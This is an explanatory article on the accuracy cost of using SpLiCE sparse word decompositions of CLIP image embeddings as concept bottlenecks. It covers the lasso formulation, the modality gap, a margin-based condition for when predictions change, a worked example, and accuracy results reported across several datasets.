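# The accuracy cost of using sparse word decompositions of CLIP as concept bottlenecks

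## CLIP, concept bottlenecks and what accuracy cost means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in one common version. The other turns text into a vector of the same length, and matching images and texts get vectors that are close together. These vectors, called CLIP embeddings, work well for sorting photographs into classes, but someone who inspects the numbers learns almost nothing about why a photograph landed in one class and not another.

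A word decomposition replaces the image's CLIP vector with a sum of the vectors of a few words, such as "coffee", "silver" or "birthday party", each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. The main method of this kind is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. If a classifier uses only those words, they form a concept bottleneck, and the classifier usually loses some accuracy. The measured loss depends on which classifiers are compared and how many words the decomposition may use.

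### Zero-shot classification and linear probes

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step embedded the images and texts from a batch of 32,768 pairs as vectors. The training objective rewarded high cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and low similarity between each image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, the embedding of a dog picture has a higher cosine similarity with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" than with that of "a photo of a truck".

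Zero-shot classification uses only that ordering. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck. The user writes "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck", and the text network embeds all three. The image network embeds the photograph. If the similarities are, say, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.15, the prediction is "dog", the class with the highest similarity. The system has seen no labelled examples from the task. The best model that Radford and colleagues trained reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes. That matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

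The wording of the class prompts affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the bird or the machine), and the texts in CLIP's training data were usually full sentences. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

In zero-shot classification, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, with weights taken from the text embedding of the class prompt. A linear probe instead learns the weights from labelled examples and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 points below that of a probe trained on the full training set, and within 3 points on only five datasets. The image embeddings therefore contain a good deal of class information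 that classification using class names alone misses.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a set of human-readable concepts, then predicts the class using only those scores. Suppose a bird classifier has two classes, "robin" and "mallard", and gives a photograph concept scores of 0.9 for "orange breast", 0.1 for "webbed feet" and 0.2 for "flat bill". The final layer's weights for these concepts are +2, −1 and −1 for robin, and −1, +2 and +2 for mallard. The weighted scores add up to 1.5 for robin and −0.3 for mallard, so the model predicts "robin", and a person can see that the orange breast decided it. If a birdwatcher thinks the orange comes from the evening light and sets that score to zero, the totals become −0.3 for robin and 0.6 for mallard, and the prediction changes to "mallard".

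Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the approach its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and this kind of correction was a large part of its appeal to them. They built models that grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, and models that identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The word "alone" in the definition matters because editing a concept no longer shows what the prediction depends on if a second path from the image to the class bypasses the concepts.

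The bottleneck lowered accuracy on the bird images. A standard network misclassified 17.5% of test images, while a model that learned the concepts first, and then the classes from the predicted concepts, misclassified 24.3%. Training both steps together, which lets the concepts shift slightly to help the task, reduced the error to 19.9%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one, so a loss of accuracy is common but not inevitable. These models learned from human labels for every concept, whereas SpLiCE has no such labels and relies only on the links between words and images that CLIP already learned.

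### Why few concepts, and why no negative weights

A bottleneck with thousands of active concepts is too long for people to read in practice. Bhalla and colleagues recommend roughly 10 to 30 words per image, partly because of a finding that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

The number comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Its 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. They then guessed which of four scene classes a model had predicted, using scores calculated from their marks. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

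| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and produced more misses, but most of the drop in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts, and the guesses hardly changed. Participants in this part of the study worked with at most 32 concepts, so the data cannot show that understanding breaks down at 32. That ceiling rests more on stated preference. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to trade brevity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for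 a bug might accept a longer list.

Bhalla and colleagues also cite work in which people describe objects with up to 20 properties. The work uses property norms, which psychologists collect by asking volunteers to list the features of a named thing and then pooling the answers. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, compared their own collection with an older, widely used one. The older set averaged 12.2 features per object and the newer one 14.4, counting only features that at least five of 30 people had named. These averages describe pooled lists, and in the older study each volunteer had only ten blank lines per object, according to *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* counts features that three people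 named and reports an average of about 22. Describing the word "zebra" is also a different task from describing a photograph of a zebra at a waterhole with a jeep behind it. Overall, the evidence supports using tens of concepts rather than hundreds, but it does not favor 20 or 32 specifically.

Researchers limit the length of the list inside the model itself because showing readers only the largest entries of a long list can leave out most of what decided the outcome. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested three earlier concept bottleneck models on the same bird dataset, keeping only the five largest weights for each class. Between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed, depending on the model.

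Negative weights can make a decomposition less informative. A photograph of a kitchen might decompose into "table" plus "kettle" minus "tiger", but the last term is true of nearly every kitchen, so it doesn't help describe this one. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a few words have natural opposites, as "day" has "night", but that "tiger" has none. Even where an opposite exists, its CLIP embedding is not the negative of the other word's embedding. When they allowed negative weights, the reconstruction (the embedding rebuilt from the weighted words) came slightly closer to the original, but the chosen words matched human captions less well. They therefore rule out negative weights and accept a slightly worse fit so that the words describe what is in the picture. This rule applies only to the weights that describe an image. A classifier trained on those weights may still count a word against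 a class, as "webbed feet" counted against "robin" above.

### Measuring the accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of a bottleneck is the accuracy of the full embedding minus the accuracy of the bottleneck, with the same backbone (the particular CLIP model), the same test images and the same class prompts:

accuracy cost = accuracy with the full embedding − accuracy with the bottleneck

If CLIP classifies 70% of the images correctly and the words classify 62% correctly, the cost is 8 points.

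Each of the three conditions can affect measured accuracy as much as the bottleneck does. The choice of prompts alone can change ImageNet accuracy by almost 5 points. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 0.693 for the smaller RN50 backbone and 0.828 for the larger ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. Comparing a bottleneck built on ViT-L/14 with the plain embedding of RN50 would therefore understate the accuracy loss by more than 13 points.

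The SpLiCE results for VOC2007, an older set of object photographs, show this kind of mismatch. With 20 to 35 words per image, SpLiCE reached an accuracy of 0.83, while CLIP reached 0.92 when Bhalla and colleagues ran it in the same set-up, a loss of 9 points. Comparing SpLiCE with the 0.83 that CLIP's developers had published would wrongly suggest no loss, because that figure comes from a different set-up.

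Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same type of classifier, either zero-shot or a trained probe. Probes often beat zero-shot classification by 10 points or more, so a probe trained on word weights can outscore zero-shot CLIP even when the decomposition has lost a lot of information. Comparing those two would show an accuracy gain that came from the labelled examples used to train the probe.

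Papers also differ in how they express the loss in accuracy. A loss in percentage points is the full embedding's accuracy minus the decomposition's. A relative loss is that difference as a share of the full embedding's accuracy. Ozdemir and colleagues tested SpLiCE on two versions of ImageNet with the RN50 backbone. They scored it by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on two groups of classes, an average that leans toward the lower of the two.

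| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Cost in points | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.389 | 30.4 | 44% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.300 | 23.0 | 43% |

In points, SpLiCE looks considerably worse on the 100-class task. In relative terms the two losses are almost the same, and the gap in points mostly reflects CLIP having more accuracy to lose on the easier task. However, the relative figure does not account for guessing. On a task with two equally common classes, a fall from 90% to 60% is a relative cost of one third, but because guessing gives 50%, the fall removes three quarters of the embedding's advantage over chance. It is safest to report both accuracies so that readers can calculate the relative cost themselves.

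Either way, the accuracy cost is a net figure. If using the word decomposition makes five correct predictions in a hundred wrong and corrects five others, the cost is zero even though ten predictions have changed.

### Two counts that both go by "sparsity"

Accuracy cost means little without the number of concepts that goes with it, and the literature uses the word "sparsity" for two different numbers.

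For word decompositions, sparsity means the number of words with a nonzero weight for one image. This is the l0 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₀, and a limit on it is called a sparsity budget. For concept bottleneck models, sparsity usually means the number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class in the final layer, averaged over the classes. Srivastava and colleagues named this second count the number of effective concepts (NEC).

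A concept bottleneck can be called sparse because each image activates few concepts or because each class uses few, and neither implies the other. SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 15,000 words. If each image gets ten of them and an ordinary linear classifier has a weight for every word in every class, the system uses 10 concepts per image but up to 15,000 per class. A different bottleneck might score 4,000 concepts for every image, almost all of them nonzero, but use only five for each class.

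The number of concepts per class also differs from the number per picture because pictures within a class vary. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pineapples, which ImageNet puts in a single class whether they are peeled or still growing in a field. Covering all the pictures in that class takes a wide range of concepts, though any one picture needs only a few. A cap on concepts per class is also more restrictive when there are fewer classes. With three classes and an average of five concepts each, the whole task can use at most 15 concepts.

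For this reason De Santis and colleagues count concepts separately for each decision. For a given image and class, they multiply each concept's score by its classifier weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. For a ten-word decomposition, this count never exceeds ten, however many weights the classifier has, because every absent word contributes zero. In training, many concept bottleneck models first subtract each concept's average score. Doing this to a word decomposition would remove the limit, because it turns the zeros of absent words into small nonzero numbers that count toward the total.

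The limit of 32 concepts comes from a study whose participants worked through one photograph at a time, so it applies most directly to the number of concepts a person reads for a single decision. Auditing everything a model treats as evidence for "pineapple" requires reading the list for the whole class, which can be long even when each image is described by ten words.

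## From an image embedding to a few words to a prediction

SpLiCE replaces the image embedding with a weighted sum of word vectors, then classifies zero-shot as CLIP does. It involves no training, so any change in the predictions comes from the difference between the embedding and the sum. The arithmetic is simple enough to work out which differences change a prediction.

### The vocabulary and the two means

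The words come from a fixed list. Bhalla and colleagues took theirs from the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, after removing unsafe material. An early version of the method used the 10,000 most common single words, and a later version used 15,000 entries, including two-word phrases. CLIP's text network embeds each entry once, and the method reuses those vectors for every image.

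Matching an image directly against these word vectors works badly because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes it with a simple model in which every embedding is the average for its modality plus a part specific to the concept. The text "an image of a dog" gets the vector μ_text + v_dog, and a photograph of a dog gets μ_img + v_dog. A decomposition needs to match the shared part, v_dog, but the raw similarity between the two vectors also depends on the two averages.

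These averages are large. Bhalla and colleagues embedded 71 words and their antonyms and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.72 within pairs. Subtracting the average word vector reduced this to 0.14, so most of the apparent similarity between opposites came from a component that nearly all words share.

SpLiCE therefore subtracts the relevant average from every vector and rescales the result to length 1:

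c_i = (g_i − μ_con) / ‖g_i − μ_con‖

z = (x − μ_img) / ‖x − μ_img‖

Here g_i is the text embedding of word i, x is the image embedding, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The word average μ_con is taken over the vocabulary, and the image average μ_img over the training photographs of MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes. The choice of MSCOCO probably matters for unusual images. Satellite photographs, for example, share many features that everyday scenes lack. Subtracting μ_img leaves those features in z, so the decomposition would have to use words to describe them in every picture.

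### Choosing the words

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine similarity with z above some threshold. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten words from 15,000, so trying them all is out of the question. Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem instead, a nonnegative version of a standard method called the lasso:

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every w_i ≥ 0

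The columns of the matrix C are the word vectors c_i, so Cw is the weighted sum of the words. The first term is the squared distance between that sum and the image embedding. In the second term, ‖w‖₁ is the total of the weights and λ is the penalty per unit of weight. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

With only one word c in the vocabulary, the solution is

w = max(c · z − λ, 0)

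where c · z is the dot product, equal to the cosine similarity because both vectors have length 1. With λ = 0.2, a word with a similarity of 0.35 gets a weight of 0.15, and a word with a similarity of 0.15 gets nothing. The penalty thus removes weak matches altogether and takes the same amount off the strong ones.

The same formula holds for each word separately if the word vectors are all at right angles to each other. Real word vectors overlap, so the solution follows a more general rule based on the residual r = z − Cw, the part of the image embedding that the words leave unexplained. Every chosen word has c_i · r = λ, and every other word has c_j · r ≤ λ. Once "dog" has a weight, the residual contains less of what "dog" and "puppy" share, so the dot product for "puppy" usually falls below λ and "puppy" gets no weight.

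The penalty λ controls the number of words only indirectly. A value of around 0.2 gave 15 to 30 words per image on most of the datasets that Bhalla and colleagues used, but images of a cluttered street and a plain white plate can get lists of different lengths at the same λ. Matching pursuit, an older method, controls the number directly. It picks the vector that best matches the residual, subtracts its contribution and repeats, so the user can stop at exactly ten words. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses it in a decomposition with a learned dictionary instead of words, and notes that the reconstruction error never rises as the list grows. The drawback is that matching pursuit is greedy, choosing one word at a time, whereas the lasso weighs all the words against each other at once.

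### Back to an embedding and a class

The weighted sum Cw lies in the centred space, so SpLiCE adds the image average back and rescales:

ẑ = (Cw + μ_img) / ‖Cw + μ_img‖

The result, ẑ, is the reconstruction. It lies in the region where CLIP embeds images, so zero-shot classification can proceed as usual, with the prompt "A photo of a …" for each class.

The paper's formula adds the average to Cw as it stands, but its text describes rescaling Cw to length 1 first. The lasso makes Cw short, so rescaling it gives the words more weight relative to the average. If Cw has length 0.45, they get about 2.2 times as much weight.

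### When a short list of words can exist

Nothing so far guarantees that a few words can come close to an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues prove that they can under a simplified account of where images and texts come from. Each one arises from a set of concept strengths, all zero or more, together with factors that carry no meaning, such as camera angle in a photograph or sentence structure in a text. They also assume that each image or text could have come from only one such combination. An exact sparse decomposition then exists under four conditions:

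1. Each image contains only a few of the many possible concepts.
2. CLIP ignores the meaningless factors, and its embeddings are linear in the concept strengths.
3. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.
4. Each concept on its own corresponds to a single word.

The proof starts from linearity, which means that the image embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, each multiplied by the strength of that concept. Since few concepts are present, the sum has few terms. Because images and texts match, we can replace each image vector with the corresponding text vector, which represents a single word. The weights are the concept strengths, so none is negative.

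None of these conditions holds exactly. The modality gap contradicts the claim that images and texts share embeddings, and subtracting the averages removes only part of the mismatch. Bhalla and colleagues give "butter chicken" as a concept that no single word covers. They consider linearity the critical condition and tested it directly.

They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, embedded the composite, and found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that was closest to it. For text, they joined two captions end to end. If CLIP were linear in this sense, the fit would be nearly perfect. The cosine similarity was about 0.76 for images from three datasets and 0.88 for captions. The fitted weights for images were between 0.42 and 0.48, so the closest sum was fairly close to a plain average.

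A cosine of 0.76 means that the two parts account for about 58% of the squared length of the composite's embedding (0.76² ≈ 0.58), compared with 77% for text, so image embeddings are only roughly linear. The test may overstate this linearity, because even two unrelated photographs would fit the composite to some degree, given the large average that all image embeddings share. However, some of the misfit may come from the blank space, since a half-empty collage is an unusual picture.

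Evidence from other networks also counts against strict linearity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reviews findings that some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction, and that others can't be extracted with a single linear operation. This evidence is weaker against SpLiCE, because an embedding can be a linear sum of concept vectors even when finding which concepts are in the sum takes several steps, and the lasso already takes many. Still, the theorem describes an ideal case. Real decompositions leave a residual, and its effect on accuracy depends on how the class scores use it.

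### What each word adds to a class score

Let t_k be the text embedding of class k. The score of that class is the dot product of the reconstruction with t_k, and it splits into separate terms:

score_k = (1/N) × [ Σ w_i (c_i · t_k) + μ_img · t_k ]

N is the length of Cw + μ_img, which is the same for every class, so it can't change which class has the highest score. Each term w_i (c_i · t_k) is the contribution of one word. Suppose "tusk" has a weight of 0.3, and its vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the prompt for "elephant" and 0.1 with the prompt for "truck". The word adds 0.12 to elephant and 0.03 to truck, so it favors elephant by 0.09. Only these differences affect the prediction, so a word can favor one class over another even if it raises the scores of both.

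The term μ_img · t_k does not come from any word. It is the same for every image and adds a fixed offset to each class's score. With an empty word list, every image would be assigned to the class with the largest offset, and a person reading the words could not see why.

Adding the average back keeps a term that CLIP's own scores already contain. If s is the length of x − μ_img, then x = μ_img + s z, and the original score is s (z · t_k) + μ_img · t_k. The two parts keep roughly their original balance only if Cw, the word part, has about the right length. When the lasso makes Cw too short, μ_img · t_k counts for more than it did in CLIP, so the choice between the paper's two rescaling methods can affect predictions.

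A fixed offset per class can concentrate errors in a few classes, as Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. They moved CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other along the line between the two averages, which adds a constant to each class score. When they moved the embeddings too far, classes with larger constants tended to receive more predictions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets. At the most damaging setting, five classes received on average 67% of the predictions that went from right to wrong, compared with 39% at the best setting. They did not test word decompositions, but a reconstruction in which the image average outweighs the words has an imbalance of the same form.

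### When a prediction survives

Leave the averages aside for a moment, and suppose that CLIP prefers class A to class B. Its margin is

m = z · (t_A − t_B) > 0

The words give Cw instead of z, and Cw = z − r. The new margin is therefore

Cw · (t_A − t_B) = m − r · (t_A − t_B)

The prediction survives when this is still positive, which means when

m > r · (t_A − t_B)

The right-hand side is the part of the original margin that came from the discarded residual. If CLIP scored A above B by 0.06 and the residual contributed 0.02 of that, A still leads by 0.04 when only the words are used. If the residual contributed 0.08, B leads by 0.02 and the prediction changes. If the residual raised B's score relative to A's, dropping it widens A's lead. With more than two classes, the prediction stays A only if A still leads every other class.

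Adding the averages back changes little. The residual becomes x − (Cw + μ_img), and the final rescaling divides all the class scores by the same number. Sato and colleagues derive the same condition for any change to zero-shot scores. The prediction changes when another class gains more on the original top class than the original margin between them. This condition determines whether the prediction agrees with CLIP's, not whether it is correct.

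The condition also explains how a poor reconstruction can classify well. Cosine similarity depends on the whole residual, in all 512 dimensions, but only the residual's component along t_A − t_B can change the choice between classes A and B.

A rough calculation shows how much the effect of the residual depends on its direction. At a cosine of 0.72, the residual has a length of about 0.69, even with the best possible rescaling. If the embeddings of two class names have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their difference has a length of about 0.63. A residual pointing exactly along that difference would shift the margin by 0.69 × 0.63, or about 0.44, enough to overturn nearly any prediction. A residual pointing in a random direction would typically shift it by 0.44/√512, or about 0.02, and CLIP's margins can easily be larger than that. With a thousand classes, the largest of these chance shifts would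 be roughly three times the typical one, so the same residual does more harm on a task with many classes.

Real residuals have structure. Lighting, texture and layout affect an image embedding in ways that class names hardly reflect, so losing that information reduces accuracy little. But the differences between two dog breeds may lie in directions that common words miss, and losing those would make the breeds harder to tell apart.

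Experiments confirm that cosine similarity is a poor guide to accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues compared their word dictionary with one of the same size learned from MSCOCO images. The learned dictionary gave reconstructions closer to the originals, but the words gave higher zero-shot accuracy. Similarly, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions computed from the image embeddings themselves reconstruct much better than SpLiCE with a comparable number of concepts. Such directions follow whatever varies most among images, while word vectors follow what varies among texts, such as the class names used in zero-shot classification.

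In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) measured both the cosine and the accuracy of several methods on 500 ImageNet classes. Nonnegative matrix factorisation, which learns a set of additive parts from the data, had a cosine of 0.74 but an accuracy of 12%. TCAV, which learns one direction per concept from example images, had a lower cosine, 0.50, but a higher accuracy, 62%. SpLiCE lay between them on both measures. The two methods with cosines of 0.90 or more did have the highest accuracies. The margin condition would suggest this, because a very short residual can't shift any margin far.

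### A worked example

A three-dimensional example without centring shows both outcomes. The vocabulary has two words, "dog" with the vector e1 = (1, 0, 0) and "grass" with the vector e2 = (0, 1, 0). The third dimension represents the look of a particular breed, which the vocabulary has no word for. The image shows a Boston bull on a lawn, and its embedding is z = (0.60, 0.40, 0.69), with length almost exactly 1.

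With λ = 0.2, the two words get the weights 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The reconstruction is (0.40, 0.20, 0) and the residual is (0.20, 0.20, 0.69). The cosine similarity between reconstruction and image is

0.32 / (0.447 × 0.998) ≈ 0.72

Suppose first that the classes are "dog" and "grass", with the same vectors as the words. CLIP's scores are 0.60 and 0.40, and the words give 0.40 and 0.20. The prediction is still "dog", and even the margin is unchanged at 0.20. This follows from the lasso's rule that the residual has the same dot product λ with every chosen word. When both classes are themselves chosen words, the residual takes equal amounts from their scores. (In the full method this is only approximate, because the class prompts are uncentred sentences.)

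Let the classes be "Boston bull", with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), and "sheepdog", with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have a large "dog" component, but Boston bull also has a component along the unnamed breed dimension, while sheepdog has one along "grass" because CLIP has learned to associate the two. CLIP scores the image at 0.894 for Boston bull and 0.720 for sheepdog. With the words alone, the scores are 0.32 and 0.44, so the prediction changes to sheepdog. The residual contributed a difference of 0.294 in favor of Boston bull, which is more than CLIP's original margin of 0.174.

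Adding the Boston bull vector to the vocabulary fixes this. The lasso gives it a weight of 0.694 and keeps "grass" at 0.20. It drops "dog", which has a dot product of only 0.045 with the new residual, so the list still has two words. The scores become 0.694 and 0.564, and the cosine rises to 0.97.

| Vocabulary | Classes compared | Scores from the image | Scores from the words | CLIP's margin | Part supplied by the residual | Prediction |
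|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, grass | dog / grass | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.400 / 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 | survives |
| dog, grass | Boston bull / sheepdog | 0.894 / 0.720 | 0.320 / 0.440 | 0.174 | 0.294 | flips |
| dog, grass, Boston bull | Boston bull / sheepdog | 0.894 / 0.720 | 0.694 / 0.564 | 0.174 | 0.044 | survives |

The table omits the final rescaling, which multiplies both scores in a pair by the same number. The first two rows have the same image, words and cosine (0.72), and differ only in their classes.

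### Missing words, shrinkage and small budgets

The prediction in the example flips because a word is missing, not because of lasso shrinkage, the amount λ that the penalty takes off each weight. Restoring the weights of "dog" and "grass" to 0.60 and 0.40 raises the cosine by less than 0.01, and the prediction is still wrong, with scores of 0.48 for Boston bull and 0.72 for sheepdog. No weights on these two words could correct it, because neither word raises the score for Boston bull more than the score for sheepdog.

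Shrinkage alone can still change a prediction. Suppose the classes are instead "dog", at (1, 0, 0), and "dog park", at roughly (0.50, 0.87, 0). CLIP scores "dog park" at about 0.65 and "dog" at 0.60. The unshrunk weights give the same scores, since neither class uses the third dimension. The lasso weights give about 0.37 for "dog park" and 0.40 for "dog", which changes the prediction. The penalty subtracted 0.20 from each word's weight, cutting "dog" by a third and "grass" by half. Rescaling the reconstruction to length 1 corrects the overall shortening but can't restore the ratio between the two weights. Refitting the chosen words' weights in a second step, without the penalty, would restore it without adding any words.

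Too small a budget instead drops words that are in the vocabulary. If λ rises to 0.4, "grass", the word for the lawn, drops out and only "dog" remains, with a weight of 0.20. The class dog now scores 0.20 and dog park 0.10. Refitting the word's weight scales both scores up by the same factor, so dog still wins. With a single word, and the averages left out, an image gets the class closest to that word, whatever else is in the picture.

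The residual is the sum of three losses. The first is the distance from the image embedding to the best nonnegative combination of all the words in the vocabulary. The second is the error added by limiting the combination to the permitted number of words. The third is the error added by using the lasso's solution instead of the best combination of that size. This comes mostly from shrinkage, but sometimes from the lasso selecting different words.

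With a real vocabulary, it is hard to tell whether accuracy is lost because words are missing or because each image is allowed too few words. SpLiCE has 15,000 vectors in a 512-dimensional space, so a long enough list of words can approximate almost any image. With 512 words per image, Bhalla and colleagues recovered all of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on three datasets. A missing word therefore reduces accuracy mainly because replacing it takes many other words. If "Boston bull" has no entry of its own, 20 words may be too few to represent it, even though some combination of 200 would be enough.

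### Leaving out nonnegativity or centring

Allowing negative weights gives the lasso more combinations to choose from, so the minimum it reaches can only go down or stay the same. That fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that reconstructions were slightly closer without the nonnegativity constraint, though the words were less apt. Such words could still help a classifier, because under the score formula a negative weight on "tiger" in a kitchen photograph lowers the scores of "tiger" and "leopard" relative to "stove".

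A negative weight on "tiger", however, does not mean "not tiger". Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every vocabulary word and compared the embeddings with and without it. The average cosine similarity was 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. CLIP therefore places "not tiger" close to "tiger", whereas negating the embedding of "tiger" would give a similarity of −1.

Centring might throw away information about the classes, because it subtracts the image average. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average itself into words. With an uncentred vocabulary they got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". With a centred one they got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". They conclude that the average mostly encodes that the input is a photograph. This seems broadly right, although "closeup" and "posed" fit some photographs better than others, and the list of words doesn't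 show how much accuracy centring might lose.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) tested reconstructions made from learned concepts on ImageNet, using six CLIP-type models. Centring both the images and the texts raised zero-shot accuracy for all six, by 2.0 points on average, and from 35.0% to 36.7% for CLIP itself. Sato and colleagues centred ordinary CLIP embeddings and found that the effect on accuracy varied by dataset. Both experiments left the averages out when scoring the classes, which removes the advantage that the averages give some classes on every image. SpLiCE adds the image average back before comparing the reconstruction with the class names, so centring affects its accuracy mainly through the words that the lasso picks and the length of their sum.

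## Zero-shot accuracy at different numbers of words

With 20 to 35 words per image, SpLiCE lost between 0 and 9 points of zero-shot accuracy on the four datasets for which Bhalla and colleagues give exact figures. Two other groups later ran SpLiCE on different image datasets and measured losses of 8 to 40 points. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, because telling bird species apart requires details that common words leave out. The rest is harder to explain because neither group reports how many words SpLiCE used per image.

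### Results from SpLiCE's developers

Bhalla and colleagues ran their main experiments on the ViT-B/32 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They used one prompt per class, without averaging over templates. They varied the number of words by changing the lasso penalty λ, and plotted the resulting accuracy curves for ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes) and MIT States (photographs of things in a particular condition, such as sliced or rusty).

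In the first version of their paper, Bhalla and colleagues report that fewer than five words per image gave accuracy similar to that of the full embedding on CIFAR-100 and MIT States. The loss was larger on ImageNet. They attribute this to its many animal classes, such as "Boston bull", which are hard to describe with a few single words. They published the curves without a table of values, so the exact loss at five or ten words is not available.

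A few words can be enough for high accuracy when the class names are ordinary words. Many CIFAR-100 classes, such as "apple" and "bicycle", are probably in the vocabulary. If "apple" has the largest weight in the decomposition of an apple photograph, the reconstruction will favor the prompt for that class, and the other words hardly matter. High accuracy on such a task means that SpLiCE found the class name, or something close to it, among the vocabulary's 15,000 entries. It is weaker evidence that the other words describe the picture well.

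Exact figures exist for four more datasets, with 20 to 35 words per image:

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP | SpLiCE | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 10 kinds of object | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| SUN397 | 397 kinds of scene | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Caltech101 | 101 kinds of object | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4 |
| VOC2007 | 20 kinds of object | 0.92 | 0.83 | 9 |

The accuracies are rounded to two decimals, so the one-point drop on SUN397 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points. The larger drops can't be explained by rounding, and they don't increase with the number of classes. VOC2007 loses the most accuracy with only 20 classes, whereas residuals pointing in random directions would hurt accuracy more on tasks with more classes. VOC2007 may lose the most because many of its photographs show several of the labelled objects. A list of words that divides its weight between a dog, a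 sofa and a person may end up closest to the wrong label. Bhalla and colleagues do not test this explanation.

These four results also come from fairly long lists, of 20 to 35 words per image. The main experiments used 5 to 20, and the top of the longer range exceeds the 32 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues cite as a limit for readers. The losses are probably larger with ten words, though the curves for CIFAR-100 and MIT States suggest that the difference is small on easy tasks.

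Losses were similarly small on two yes-or-no tasks using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.91 to 0.88 for whether the person wears glasses. Guessing gives about 0.50 on the glasses task, so the 3-point loss is about 7% of CLIP's advantage over chance. It is unclear how many words these results used, because both versions of the paper report the same four accuracies even though their general set-ups differ. The earlier version used 15 to 30 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, and the later one used 5 to 20 words from a vocabulary of 15,000 entries.

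With 512 words per image, the loss disappears:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE with 512 words |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 0.552 | 0.552 |

A list of 512 words has as many numbers as the embedding it replaces and is too long to be practical to read. The small gain on CIFAR-100 is possible because discarding the residual can also correct wrong predictions.

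In the first version of their paper, Bhalla and colleagues concluded that the improved interpretability "does not come at a cost to downstream performance". In the final version, they describe a trade-off in which users decide how much performance to give up, and they call the loss at 20 to 35 words minor. The later wording fits the evidence better, even the evidence in the first version. That version already included the weaker ImageNet results and a drop of about 15% in recall, a measure of how often a search finds the right match, even with about 50 words per image.

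### Random and learned dictionaries

To test whether any large set of directions would do as well as the words, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 15,000 word vectors with 15,000 random directions in the same 512-dimensional space. The lasso works as before, but the directions it selects have no meaning. The words gave much higher zero-shot accuracy than the random directions, though they were often no better in cosine similarity to the original embedding.

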